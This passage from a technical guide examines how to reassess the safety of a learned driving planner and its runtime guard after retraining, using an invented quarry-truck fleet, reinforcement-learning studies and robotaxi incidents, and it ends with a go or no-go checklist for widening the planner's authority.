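| Traffic | Crashes per km without the guard, stage 2 → stage 5 | Guard's coverage | Crashes per km with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
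| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, the later network drove more safely by itself, but the guarded car crashed more often. With twice as many vehicles, the network alone had 26% fewer crashes, while the guarded car had 18% more. A single stage of training could have the same effect. Between stages 3 and 4, with twice as many pedestrians, the crash rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64 for the network alone but rose from 0.204 to 0.218 for the guarded car.

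An assessor who had measured the coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still applied at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. The simulated car had 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

These cars were far worse than any a company would put on a road, and the guarded car still became safer over the training as a whole, with crashes in normal traffic falling from 0.228 per kilometre at stage 1 to 0.125 at stage 5. Terrosi and colleagues present the reversal as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Because it exists, a safety case cannot assume without evidence that a better planner makes a safer truck.

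### The same effect in the quarry

Here is what could happen to the trucks:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Triggers the guard misses | 1 in 1,000 | 15 in 1,000 |
| Mishaps per million hours | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Most of the old planner's triggers came from driving at heaps of pale rock in plain view, which the scanner detects easily. The retrained planner recognizes the heaps. If nothing else had changed, the guard would still miss the same few difficult cases. They would make up a larger share of the remaining triggers, about 10 in 1,000, but the mishap rate would stay at 1.0. For the rate to rise, the new planner must also make more of the mistakes that the guard misses. Perhaps it has learned to save time by driving close to rock walls, where obstacles come into view too late for the brakes. Something similar must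 have happened in the simulated car, because it had more crashes per kilometre that the guard failed to prevent.

The manager could not detect this change from the operating record. At 15,000 hours a year, the fleet would go from one mishap every 67 years to one every 44. The manager would see justified interventions fall from about 15 a year to one or two, which looks like a success but is far too few to measure the new miss rate. Engineers therefore have to search for the new planner's remaining mistakes in simulation and test the guard on those. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the learned component and the guard together at every change, and admit that this is much more work than assessing each separately.

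### Training behind the guard

The guard can also affect what the planner learns. If the supplier lets the planner keep learning by trial and error on the trucks, the planner might direct one toward a parked loader at full speed. The guard stops the truck, the training program records a safe stop, and the planner's command earns the same score as a sensible one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing, in which a filter converts many unsafe commands into the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward however dangerous they were.

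In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to find out whether training with the guard makes a controller dependent on it. The tasks included balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft, which meant coming within 20 m of a second craft at no more than 0.2 m/s. In the docking task, the guard enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the two craft got closer. After training, they tested each controller with the guard on and with it off.

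Controllers trained with a guard sometimes came to depend on it. Those that had learned to balance the pendulum did just as well without the guard, but many of those that had learned to dock did not. Chance played a part, since controllers with the same training set-up but different random starting values could differ in whether they depended on the guard.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Both groups also tried penalizing the controller during training, either when the guard intervened or when the controller proposed an unsafe action.

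| Task | Training | Success with the guard | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Guard only | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Guard and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Guard and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Reaching a goal (Yang and colleagues) | Guard only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
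| Reaching a goal (Yang and colleagues) | Guard and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When Yang and colleagues trained the robot with neither a guard nor a penalty, it succeeded 51.4% of the time. Training with the guard but no penalty therefore left the robot worse at avoiding obstacles by itself than training with neither. Penalties usually helped, but in the two-dimensional docking task, fewer than half of the attempts without the guard still succeeded. Hamilton and colleagues most consistently produced a controller that worked alone by training it without a guard and penalizing actual safety violations, which is acceptable only in simulation.

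Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles. When they removed the safety filter from robots trained with it by a standard method, 98.3% of runs ended in a collision. They attribute the collisions to action aliasing and to a gap in the training data, which contained almost no near-collisions because the filter had prevented them.

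The remedy has two parts. The robots learn only from the commands that the filter carried out, which reduced collisions to 8.0% of runs. They also learn to copy the filter's response in thousands of artificial near-collisions. With both parts, robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 runs without a filter. With 16 such robots together instead of three, 7% of runs had a collision, so the robots were less able to do without the filter in situations unlike those they had trained for.

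A controller's dependence on a safety filter does not harm its performance if the filter stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained and operated with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one whose training accounts for the safety rules. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in operation so that the controller can learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

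The quarry's guard is imperfect, so a planner that depends on it adds risk even while the guard stays in place. If the planner left ordinary braking to the guard and triggered it every 10 hours instead of every 1,000, the mishap rate would rise to one per 10,000 hours, assuming the guard's miss rate stayed the same. The real rate would probably be lower, because many of the extra triggers would be easy for the guard to handle, but the manager has no reason to accept the added risk.

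Penalizing interventions could reduce the guard's coverage even further. Terrosi and colleagues raise this question about using the guard's alarms in training, but nobody has yet tested it in their set-up. A further reduction seems likely, since a planner that learns to avoid the mistakes the guard detects will be left mainly with mistakes the guard misses. The supplier would do better to penalize violations of the stopping rule in a simulator, where the true distance to every obstacle is known.

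### What the old record can still support

Some of the manager's confidence still holds after retraining, without any new calculation. The 92% probability that the guarded truck has no dangerous design fault came from verifying the braking program and checking the hazard analysis. A perfect guard keeps the truck safe with any planner, so the 92% still applies if the hazard analysis covers whatever the new planner does. The manager loses the increase from 92% to 95%, which came from the clean record, and the confidence horizon has to start again.

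To reuse the old record, the manager needs a justified belief that connects the two versions. Regulators already accept informal beliefs of this kind. In the United States, a new medical device can qualify for simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show how much such a belief is worth. The assessor has to justify two figures:

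- c, the probability that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old system's
- 1 − α, the probability that the old system's pfd is no higher than some limit p_A

Both statements are true with a probability of at least c − α, and the new system's pfd is then at most p_A. In every other case, the method assumes the worst, that the new system fails on every demand. Before any tests of the new system, its expected pfd is therefore at most

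1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A).

With 99% confidence that the old pfd was no higher than 1 in 1,000, and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, the bound is 0.11. Nearly all of that comes from the remaining 10% chance that the new system is worse. Successful tests of the new system reduce the bound quickly, to 0.005 after 10 demands and 0.00104 after 1,000. But it can never fall below 0.001, because the assessor has claimed only that the new system is no worse than the old one, whose pfd might have been as high as 1 in 1,000. This limit disappears if the assessor also gives some probability to the old system having been perfect. If that probability is 50%, the bound falls to 0.000037 after 10,000 successful demands.

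Littlewood and colleagues warn that using everything the assessor believed about the old system's pfd as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be no worse. A serious fault in the old system may survive in the new one in a milder form that causes failures too rarely to show up in testing. In one of their examples, the old system's average pfd is 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 successful demands on the new system, the reused prior gives an expected pfd of about 0.8 in 10,000, by our calculation, but the worst case is 1.4 in 10,000.

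For the quarry, c has to describe the guarded truck, not just its planner. In the simulated car, the stage 5 network drove better than the stage 2 network, but the car as a whole did not improve. A supplier who shows only that the new planner drives better has therefore not yet justified a value for c.

### How doubt about the improvement limits the benefit

Salako and colleagues extend the method to claims that a failure rate is below a required limit. They return to the developer that needed 69 million miles without a death. This developer is 90% confident that each version of its self-driving cars meets a goal 100 times stricter than the limit, which they round to one death per 100 million miles. If the developer ignores the old version's record, a new version needs about 75 million miles for 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

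If the developer is also 95% confident that the new version is no worse, and the old version has driven 460 million miles without a death, the formula reduces the requirement to about 17 million miles. Strangely, if the old version has driven 7.5 billion miles without a death, the new one needs about 88 million, which is more than it would need with no earlier version.

The cause is the remaining 5% of doubt, which a conservative method assigns to the worst case, in which an extraordinarily safe old version is followed by a new one that just misses the required limit. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version was extraordinarily safe, and therefore makes this combination more likely.

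Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change*, remove the problem by using a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe that the new version is no worse with probability φ, however safe the old one really was. If the old version then has an extremely long clean record, and φ is higher than the assessor's initial confidence in each version, the confidence that the new version meets the limit p is at least

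φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Here ε is the stricter goal and n is the number of miles that the new version has driven without a death. When n is zero, the formula gives exactly φ. However long the old record is, it cannot guarantee more confidence in a new version than the assessor has in the improvement itself. With the same car example, the formula gives these results:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Miles without a death that the new version needs for 95% confidence |
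|---|---|
| 90% | 75 million |
| 92% | 51 million |
| 94% | 19 million |
| 95% | None |

At 90%, the old record saves nothing, because the developer already had that much confidence in the new version.

The stronger belief is easiest to justify when the update only adds protection. If the quarry fits each truck with a second, independent scanner that can also apply the brakes, the two scanners together miss only obstacles that the first would have missed alone. Design mistakes could still make the truck less safe, but that is rare. This argument does not apply to retraining. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that an update meant to improve performance gives no reason to expect better safety, and they leave such updates to future work.

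The supplier could try to estimate φ from its own history. If all ten of its past updates had succeeded, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods would give a probability of 11 in 12, or about 92%, that the next will succeed. But the supplier would have to know that each of the ten had left the guarded trucks no less safe, and an increase from 1.0 to 1.5 mishaps per million hours would not have shown up in any customer's log.

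### When a learned component replaces a conventional one

A neighbouring quarry has driven its trucks for ten years with a conventional program that follows fixed routes, and it now wants a learned planner that can choose its own. The program's long record can make it harder to be confident that the planner is no worse. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the program is perfect, meaning that it has no dangerous fault. If it is perfect, the planner must also be perfect to be no worse. If the assessor gives the planner at most a 7% chance of being perfect, the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the program can be at most 57%, which is the sum of the 50% chance that the program is imperfect and the 7% chance that the planner is perfect.

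With c = 0.57 and the same 99% confidence that the old program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 1,000, the formula from Littlewood and colleagues gives an expected pfd of up to 0.44 for the learned replacement before any tests. An excellent record for the old program therefore makes it harder to believe that a learned replacement is as good.

A guard makes the claim of perfection more plausible, because a planner and a guard together may be perfect even if the planner alone is not. The assessor still can't infer the guard's reliability from its record on the old trucks, because a cautious program on fixed routes rarely needs a guard. If the guard was needed three times in ten years and worked each time, the assessor could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 63% of the situations that call for it. A learned planner would also cause different situations.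 The old program is more useful as a reference and a fallback, because engineers can compare its speeds and stops with the planner's on the fixed routes, and the site can return to it if the planner does badly.

### A procedure for each update

The manager and the supplier can agree on the following steps before the next version arrives:

1. **Compare both versions on a frozen test set.** The supplier runs the old and new planners on the same recorded and simulated scenes, as Terrosi and colleagues did, and never trains on them. Engineers compare the results scene by scene, because a version that corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 5 new ones would look like a clear improvement in the total. They also add new scenes regularly, since a supplier that keeps adjusting the planner until it passes will gradually fit it to the test.
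2. **Replay past interventions.** The quarry has 15 justified interventions and 20 dangerous proposals from the shadow trial. Engineers start a simulation a few seconds before each one and let the new planner drive. If it passes all 35, they can be 95% confident that it would repeat fewer than about 8% of such mistakes. The result is worth less if the supplier trained the planner on those scenes.
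3. **Test the new planner and the guard together.** Engineers search in simulation for scenes where the new planner causes a trigger, then measure how often the guard misses. They reject the update if the estimated mishap rate has risen, even if the planner drives better. They also run the planner with the simulated guard switched off to see whether it has become dependent.
4. **Repeat shadow operation.** For 30 days, the old planner drives behind the guard while the new one runs in shadow. Reviewers concentrate on encounters where the two versions disagree, since these are where the old record is least informative, and check a random sample of the rest.
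5. **Start with one truck.** The other four keep the old version. Bishop and colleagues recommend gradual expansion for any new type of vehicle, and a retrained planner is close to being one. With the same multiple of five as in the pilot, one month without a mishap on one truck supports a month with all five, and the two months together support another six for the fleet.

During the first month, people should stay off the roads the updated truck uses, since the new version has no record yet. If the guard ever misses a trigger, the trucks go back to the old version while engineers investigate.

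This procedure takes at least two months, which limits how often the supplier can update the planner. If a new version arrived every month and went straight onto all five trucks, no version would collect more than five truck-months of experience. The supplier should therefore combine routine improvements into one or two updates a year. An urgent correction is different, because the version on the trucks has a known fault. If the old planner misjudges one bend, the manager can close that bend or have people drive it, and use the time to test the correction properly.

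## Widening the component's authority and removing the guard

Once the updated planner has settled in, the quarry's owner wants more from the trucks. There are four requests: ten more trucks, work through winter nights, a guard that brakes later, and eventually no guard at all. The table lists them in order of risk. (All the quarry figures in this section are invented or calculated from invented ones.)

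| Decision | Earlier evidence that still applies | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| More trucks | Nearly all of it, if the trucks and the site are the same | Encounters between trucks, and faults that stop many trucks at once |
| Larger operating domain | The verification of the braking program, and hours driven in comparable conditions | A new hazard analysis, sensor and brake tests, and shadow operation in the new conditions |
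| Looser guard limits | The record of what the planner did before the old limit | Brake tests, and trials of the planner between the old limit and the new one |
| No guard | The planner's trigger rate and the shadow log | Proof that the planner is safe by itself |

### What each step leaves behind

Adding trucks uses up the confidence horizon faster, as the fleet calculations showed. It also changes the demands, because trucks can meet more often. Going from five trucks to 15 raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 105. Each truck then has 14 others to meet instead of four, so it could meet another about 3.5 times as often as in the pilot. The earlier truck-months contain too few of these meetings.

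A larger fleet can also fail all at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's taxis stopped in the street while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Hundreds of cars asking for help together can block a city, even though one causes only a minor delay. The quarry should rehearse a failed radio link or a sudden dust storm with the whole fleet before it relies on 15 trucks.

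Adding winter nights enlarges the operating domain. The proof that the braking program responds correctly to a measured distance still holds in the dark, but the assumed deceleration of 3 m/s² does not hold on ice. The 92% probability that the guarded truck has no dangerous design fault also depended on a hazard analysis of the old conditions. Someone has to redo that analysis, and people should drive the first winter nights while the planner runs in shadow. Adding darkness and ice separately makes a failure easier to explain.

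Loosening the limit would also leave the planner in control closer to obstacles at a given speed than it has been before. At 8 m/s, the guard now brakes when an obstacle is 14.7 m away. If it assumed a deceleration of 3.5 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², it would brake at 13.1 m. Trucks have been between those two distances before, but always with the guard braking, so the record doesn't show what the planner does there. Another two years of operation under the old limit wouldn't show it either.

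The manager can run the looser guard in shadow while the old one keeps control, then use the log to count how many of the 40 false stops the new limit would have avoided. Engineers can't tell from the log what the planner would have done next, so they need simulations that start from the logged interventions, followed by runs at a foam dummy. They also need brake tests with worn tyres and full loads. If a truck can brake at only 3 m/s² but the guard is set for 3.5 m/s², the truck can hit the obstacle at 3 m/s.

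Removing the guard discards the most evidence. The 92% no longer applies, and the two clean years were the result of the planner and guard working together. The only remaining evidence is that the guard triggered 15 times in a year. Google and Waymo found that 1 in 5 manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. At that rate, the trucks would have about three collisions a year without the guard. Nobody knows whether that fraction applies to a quarry, but even a much lower one would mean an unacceptable number of collisions.

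### Departing from a trusted policy only where there is data

Two lines of research replace the manager's judgement with a rule. Both begin with a trusted policy, a way of choosing an action in each situation.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts with a fixed set of data that the trusted policy has collected. The algorithm counts how often each action occurs in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action exactly as often as the trusted policy did in that situation. It may move the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated score among those whose counts meet the threshold.

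Suppose the trusted policy has passed a parked loader 100 times, and the threshold is 25 examples. The shares and scores below come from an illustration by Laroche and colleagues, but the actions and counts are invented.

| Action | Examples | Estimated score | Trusted policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Pass slowly on the left | 40 | 2 | 40% | 0% |
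| Pass slowly on the right | 30 | 3 | 30% | 70% |
| Pass at normal speed | 20 | 4 | 20% | 20% |

Passing at normal speed has the best score, but 20 examples are too few to trust that estimate, so its share stays at 20%. The algorithm can only move the 40% from the left side to the right, which raises the average estimated score from 2.6 to 3.0.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is at most ζ below the trusted policy's. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, turn this into the number of examples needed:

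N = 32V² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × ln(2·S·A·2ˢ / δ).

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and V the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with a reward now. Halving the tolerated loss ζ quadruples the threshold N.

With 100 situations, 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and both ζ and δ at 0.1, the formula requires about 100 million examples of an action in a situation before the policy may change how often it takes that action there. Wienhöft and colleagues derive tighter formulas, but these still require more than 10 million. The quarry's trucks meet 100 obstacles a day, so they would take over 270 years to collect 10 million examples, even if every encounter involved the same situation and action.

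In practice, researchers pick a much lower threshold and check the results by experiment. Laroche and colleagues used values of about 5 to 20. In one test, a simulated grid of 25 squares, the trusted policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. With a threshold of 20, the formula guarantees only that the new policy loses no more than about 126, by our calculation, which is meaningless on that scale. Over 100,000 repetitions, the average of the algorithm's worst 1% of runs still almost always at least matched the trusted policy's score, while ordinary learning from the same data sometimes produced disastrous policies.

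A version with a neural network was also tested on a simulated helicopter. Ordinary training produced a policy that performed worse on average than the trusted one. With a threshold of at least 8, the new policy outperformed the trusted one even when averaged over only the new policy's worst 10% of runs.

The method assumes that the trusted policy is already safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the method's guarantee concerns reward and does not limit the chance of reaching a dangerous state. They add a shield, which uses the data to calculate the highest plausible chance of reaching such a state after each action and forbids actions for which that chance exceeds a limit. The shield prevented unsafe policies in most of their tests on four benchmarks, but it also needs data. With 100 examples, the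 inequality they use can estimate a probability only to within about 20 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence.

A more basic obstacle for the quarry is that the braking program always does the same thing in the same situation. Every other action therefore has a count of zero in its data, and the algorithm would copy the braking program for ever. This method can improve on a trusted policy only if that policy safely varies its behaviour.

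These papers test their methods in simulation. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) tested a related method on real medical records, but that is still some way from letting a new policy control a machine. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), a review of the field, concludes that the guarantees help only with huge amounts of data.

### Expanding a region proved safe

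The second approach gathers new data, but only where the machine can recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety by a region of attraction, a set of states from which the controller always returns the machine to a chosen target state without letting it leave the set.

They find the region with a Lyapunov function v, which works like height in a bowl. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step takes the machine to a lower height, the machine must end up at the bottom. Since nobody knows exactly how the machine will move, a statistical model predicts the next state with a margin of error. A state passes if

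u(x) < v(x) − Lτ,

where u(x) is the greatest plausible height after the next step. The computer can check only a grid of states, so the term Lτ allows for the gaps between them: τ is the spacing of the grid, and L limits how fast the change in height can vary from one state to another.

For example, suppose a state has height 10 and the grid allowance is 0.2, so the state passes only if the worst-case next height is below 9.8. If the model predicts a next height of 9.2, give or take 0.9, the worst case is 10.1 and the state fails. Once nearby measurements have reduced the margin of error to 0.5, the worst case is 9.7 and the state passes. The engineers now know enough to let the machine enter that state, although the machine itself has not changed.

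The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the controller, then find the largest height below which every grid state passes. The states below that height form the safe region.
2. Within that region, choose the state and action about which the model is least certain, provided that even the worst plausible result stays inside.
3. Drive the machine there, try the action, and let the current controller bring it back.
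4. Add the measurement to the model and start again.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never leaves its true region of attraction while it learns. The proof assumes an initial controller that is safe in some small region, a suitable function v, a model whose margins of error are accurate, and a machine whose behaviour changes smoothly from one state to the next. A quarry truck that rolls from gravel onto ice could violate the last assumption.

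Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that a small network had to balance upright. They gave the algorithm a model of the pendulum with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen. To speed up learning, they used narrower margins of error than the proof requires, so the experiment supports the idea but does not fully test the guarantee.

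The grid is the main barrier to larger machines. With 100 points for each variable, a pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 grid states, but a machine with six variables needs a trillion. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that the 2017 method also relies on someone resetting the machine by hand at each step.

Their own method, which needs no grid, adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come, and switches to a conservative policy if the total would reach a fixed budget. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the learned policy may continue if the forecast is 3 but not if it is 5. During training in simulation, a run ends whenever the conservative policy would have to take over, which pushes the learned policy to avoid takeovers. The guarantee limits the average cost, so it is better suited to minor accidents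 than to fatal ones.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) describes a simpler method that adjusts a few controller settings on a real robot and tries only those it estimates to be safe. This restriction can keep it from finding better settings. *GoSafe* (2021) reports that, in experiments with a pendulum on a rotating arm, an earlier method of this kind never left its initial safe region, although a better setting lay outside it.

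By 2026, Wendl and colleagues had tested their method on real hardware. Vignola, Lee and colleagues had also tested theirs on hardware, in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A humanoid robot and a small drone ran policies from *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the policies were trained in simulation, so the physical machines did not explore during training. These are laboratory trials, and operating a 60-tonne truck safely near people is much harder.

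The common requirement is some prior knowledge. Without it, Vignola and colleagues write, no policy can be certified as safe, and safe exploration makes no sense. For the quarry, the most useful lesson is to move a limit in small steps. The guard's limit could move from 14.7 m to 14.3 m, and the next step would depend on tests inside the new 0.4 m.

### When the guard is a person

Robotaxi companies have already removed a guard on a large scale, but that guard was a human safety driver. A person can recognize dangers that nobody listed in advance, such as somebody lying in the road, which the quarry's scanner would miss. However, engineers cannot verify a driver the way they verify a braking program, and a driver's attention fades when there is little to do.

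In 2013 Google let employees commute in prototype cars that drove themselves on motorways. Cameras filmed some employees using their phones, putting on make-up and sleeping. Google gave up on a product that needed a driver to take over, and worked towards one that did not.

Because a driver's attention fades when rescues are rare, a better car can be more dangerous. To use invented figures again, suppose a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 hours and its driver fails 1 time in 100. That gives 10 mishaps per million hours. If an update makes rescues ten times rarer but the bored driver now fails 1 time in 8, the figure rises to 12.5. Terrosi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with a conventional guard, but there it came from a change in the hazards, whereas with a human guard inattention alone can cause it.

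The danger became clear on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving so that it and Uber's system would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter, and its system avoided the collision in 17. Uber had also made its own software wait a second before braking hard, to reduce false alarms. Uber had therefore removed one conventional guard and weakened another, which left the inattentive driver as the last protection.

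### How Waymo and Tesla removed the driver

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began testing with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. It published its evidence the same month in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles, nearly all with a safety driver. For each takeover by the driver, Waymo simulated what would have happened without it.

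The result was 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 real and 29 only in simulation. The drivers had therefore prevented more than half of the contacts the cars would have had alone. Counting only real collisions would have made the cars look far safer than they were, which is why the quarry needs to replay its interventions. None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause a life-threatening injury. Only 65,000 of the miles were driverless, so the decision to expand rested mostly on supervised driving and simulation.

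The later record supports Waymo's decision to remove the driver, since its driverless cars have had about one twentieth as many serious-injury crashes per mile as human drivers in the same areas. But the decision also meant that no driver was there to notice the fault that led to the school-bus recall.

Tesla took a shorter route. In June 2025 it opened a small service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers in some cars with no employee on board. Its main published evidence at that point was the distance between crashes for customers' cars using its driver-assistance software, but those customers were supervising the software, so the figures reflect the car and driver together. Tesla also had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes blacked out in the regulator's public data, so outsiders could not repeat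 for Tesla the analysis that Waymo had published in 2020.

Removing the driver also removes a recovery action, as an accident involving the General Motors subsidiary Cruise shows. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but a human driver would probably have realized that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

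### Criteria and rules for release

Before a company runs a new driverless car, it cannot have statistical proof that the car rarely kills people. Bishop and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as near misses, which may predict accidents before any happen. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner propose that a company may release a car with limited data on lagging indicators if the company does a practicable amount of testing, engineers the car rigorously, has a strong safety culture, and commits to measuring safety after release and acting on the results.

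This is a realistic description of how a responsible company would decide, but it doesn't define how much trust is enough. Good engineering and a good culture are also weaker evidence about a particular product than they seem, as Littlewood and Strigini argued about development methods. A company is a poor judge of its own culture, and pedestrians bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it. The confidence horizon helps with the question of how much trust is enough by quantifying the next step, but only for an assessor who can justify the starting belief.

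Koopman also led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. It requires a safety case, independent assessment, and indicators for checking the safety case's claims during operation. Bloomfield and colleagues class it as an approach that sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. It sets no maximum crash rate and is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

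The law differs a good deal between countries:

- **Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle needs authorisation, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for passenger pilots from spring 2026.
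- **United Nations.** Regulation 157, which many countries apply, covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. Approval involves an audit of the manufacturer's safety management as well as tests. The UN's vehicle forum set June 2026 as its target for a general regulation on automated driving, built around a safety case and monitoring in service.
- **United States.** Federal law has long let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, with the regulator collecting crash reports and ordering recalls afterwards. States control access to the road. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service, and Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

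California's sequence is closest to the stages in this section, because a company needs a new permission to remove the human guard. None of these road rules covers trucks inside a fenced quarry. Workplace safety law applies there, and the manager has to set the stages.

### Whether to retire the guard

The case for keeping a guard permanently is that it protects against mistakes nobody has seen yet, limits the damage from a bad update, and provides most of the manager's confidence. The quarry also lacks the robotaxi companies' strongest reason to remove their safety drivers, because a scanner and a small program cost little to run compared with a human driver.

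The case for retiring it starts from the fact that a guard's benefit shrinks as the planner improves, while its false alarms continue. Let t be the number of collisions a year that the guard prevents and f the number of false stops. If a false stop has a probability q of causing an equally serious collision, the guard reduces collisions as long as

t > f × q.

With three prevented collisions and 40 false stops, the quarry's guard is worth keeping for any q below 7.5%. If q is 1 in 10,000, the false stops cause 0.004 collisions a year, and the guard does net harm only if the planner would have fewer than one collision in 250 years without it. At 15,000 hours a year, that is one in 3.75 million hours. To be 95% confident that the planner was that good, the site would need about 11 million collision-free hours without the guard, or 750 years.

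So removing the guard could be right, but the manager would have no way to know. That changes if false stops are much more dangerous. If 1 in 100 caused a serious collision (q = 1/100), the break-even point would be one collision in 37,500 hours, which the fleet could demonstrate in about 7.5 years. But a site with false stops that dangerous should repair the guard or change the recovery action, perhaps by slowing the truck before stopping it, long before it considers removing the guard.

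Waymo's experience is good evidence that a company can remove a human guard, but much weaker evidence for removing a conventional one, because Waymo's cars kept backup systems for detecting and avoiding collisions. For the quarry, it is better to keep the guard and reduce its false stops.

### A go or no-go check for the quarry

The manager can apply the same check to each request:

1. Does the request change only one thing? If not, split it.
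2. Which situations become possible that the guard or the site rules used to prevent? Someone who repairs or drives trucks should help to write the list.
3. Does the record contain each of those situations, with the planner in control? A count of zero means no-go until tests have supplied examples.
4. Does the confidence horizon, calculated only from comparable hours with the current version, cover the whole period requested?
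5. Has the guard passed its fault-injection tests under the new conditions?
6. Can the site return to the previous stage within a day, and who will order it? A missed trigger should be enough to do so.

A single "no" stops the request. Suppose the updated planner has now driven 36 truck-months without a mishap or a missed trigger. With a multiple of five, that record supports another 180 truck-months.

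| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more trucks | Go, five at a time | The horizon covers 15 trucks for 12 months, but the site must first test meetings between trucks and a failed radio link |
| Winter nights | No-go for now | The record has no hours on ice or in the dark, so people drive while the planner runs in shadow |
| Braking at 13.1 m instead of 14.7 m | No-go for now | The planner has never been in control in that band, and the site has not shown that every truck can brake at 3.5 m/s² |
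| No guard | No-go | The planner still causes triggers, and the site cannot collect enough evidence that it is safe alone |
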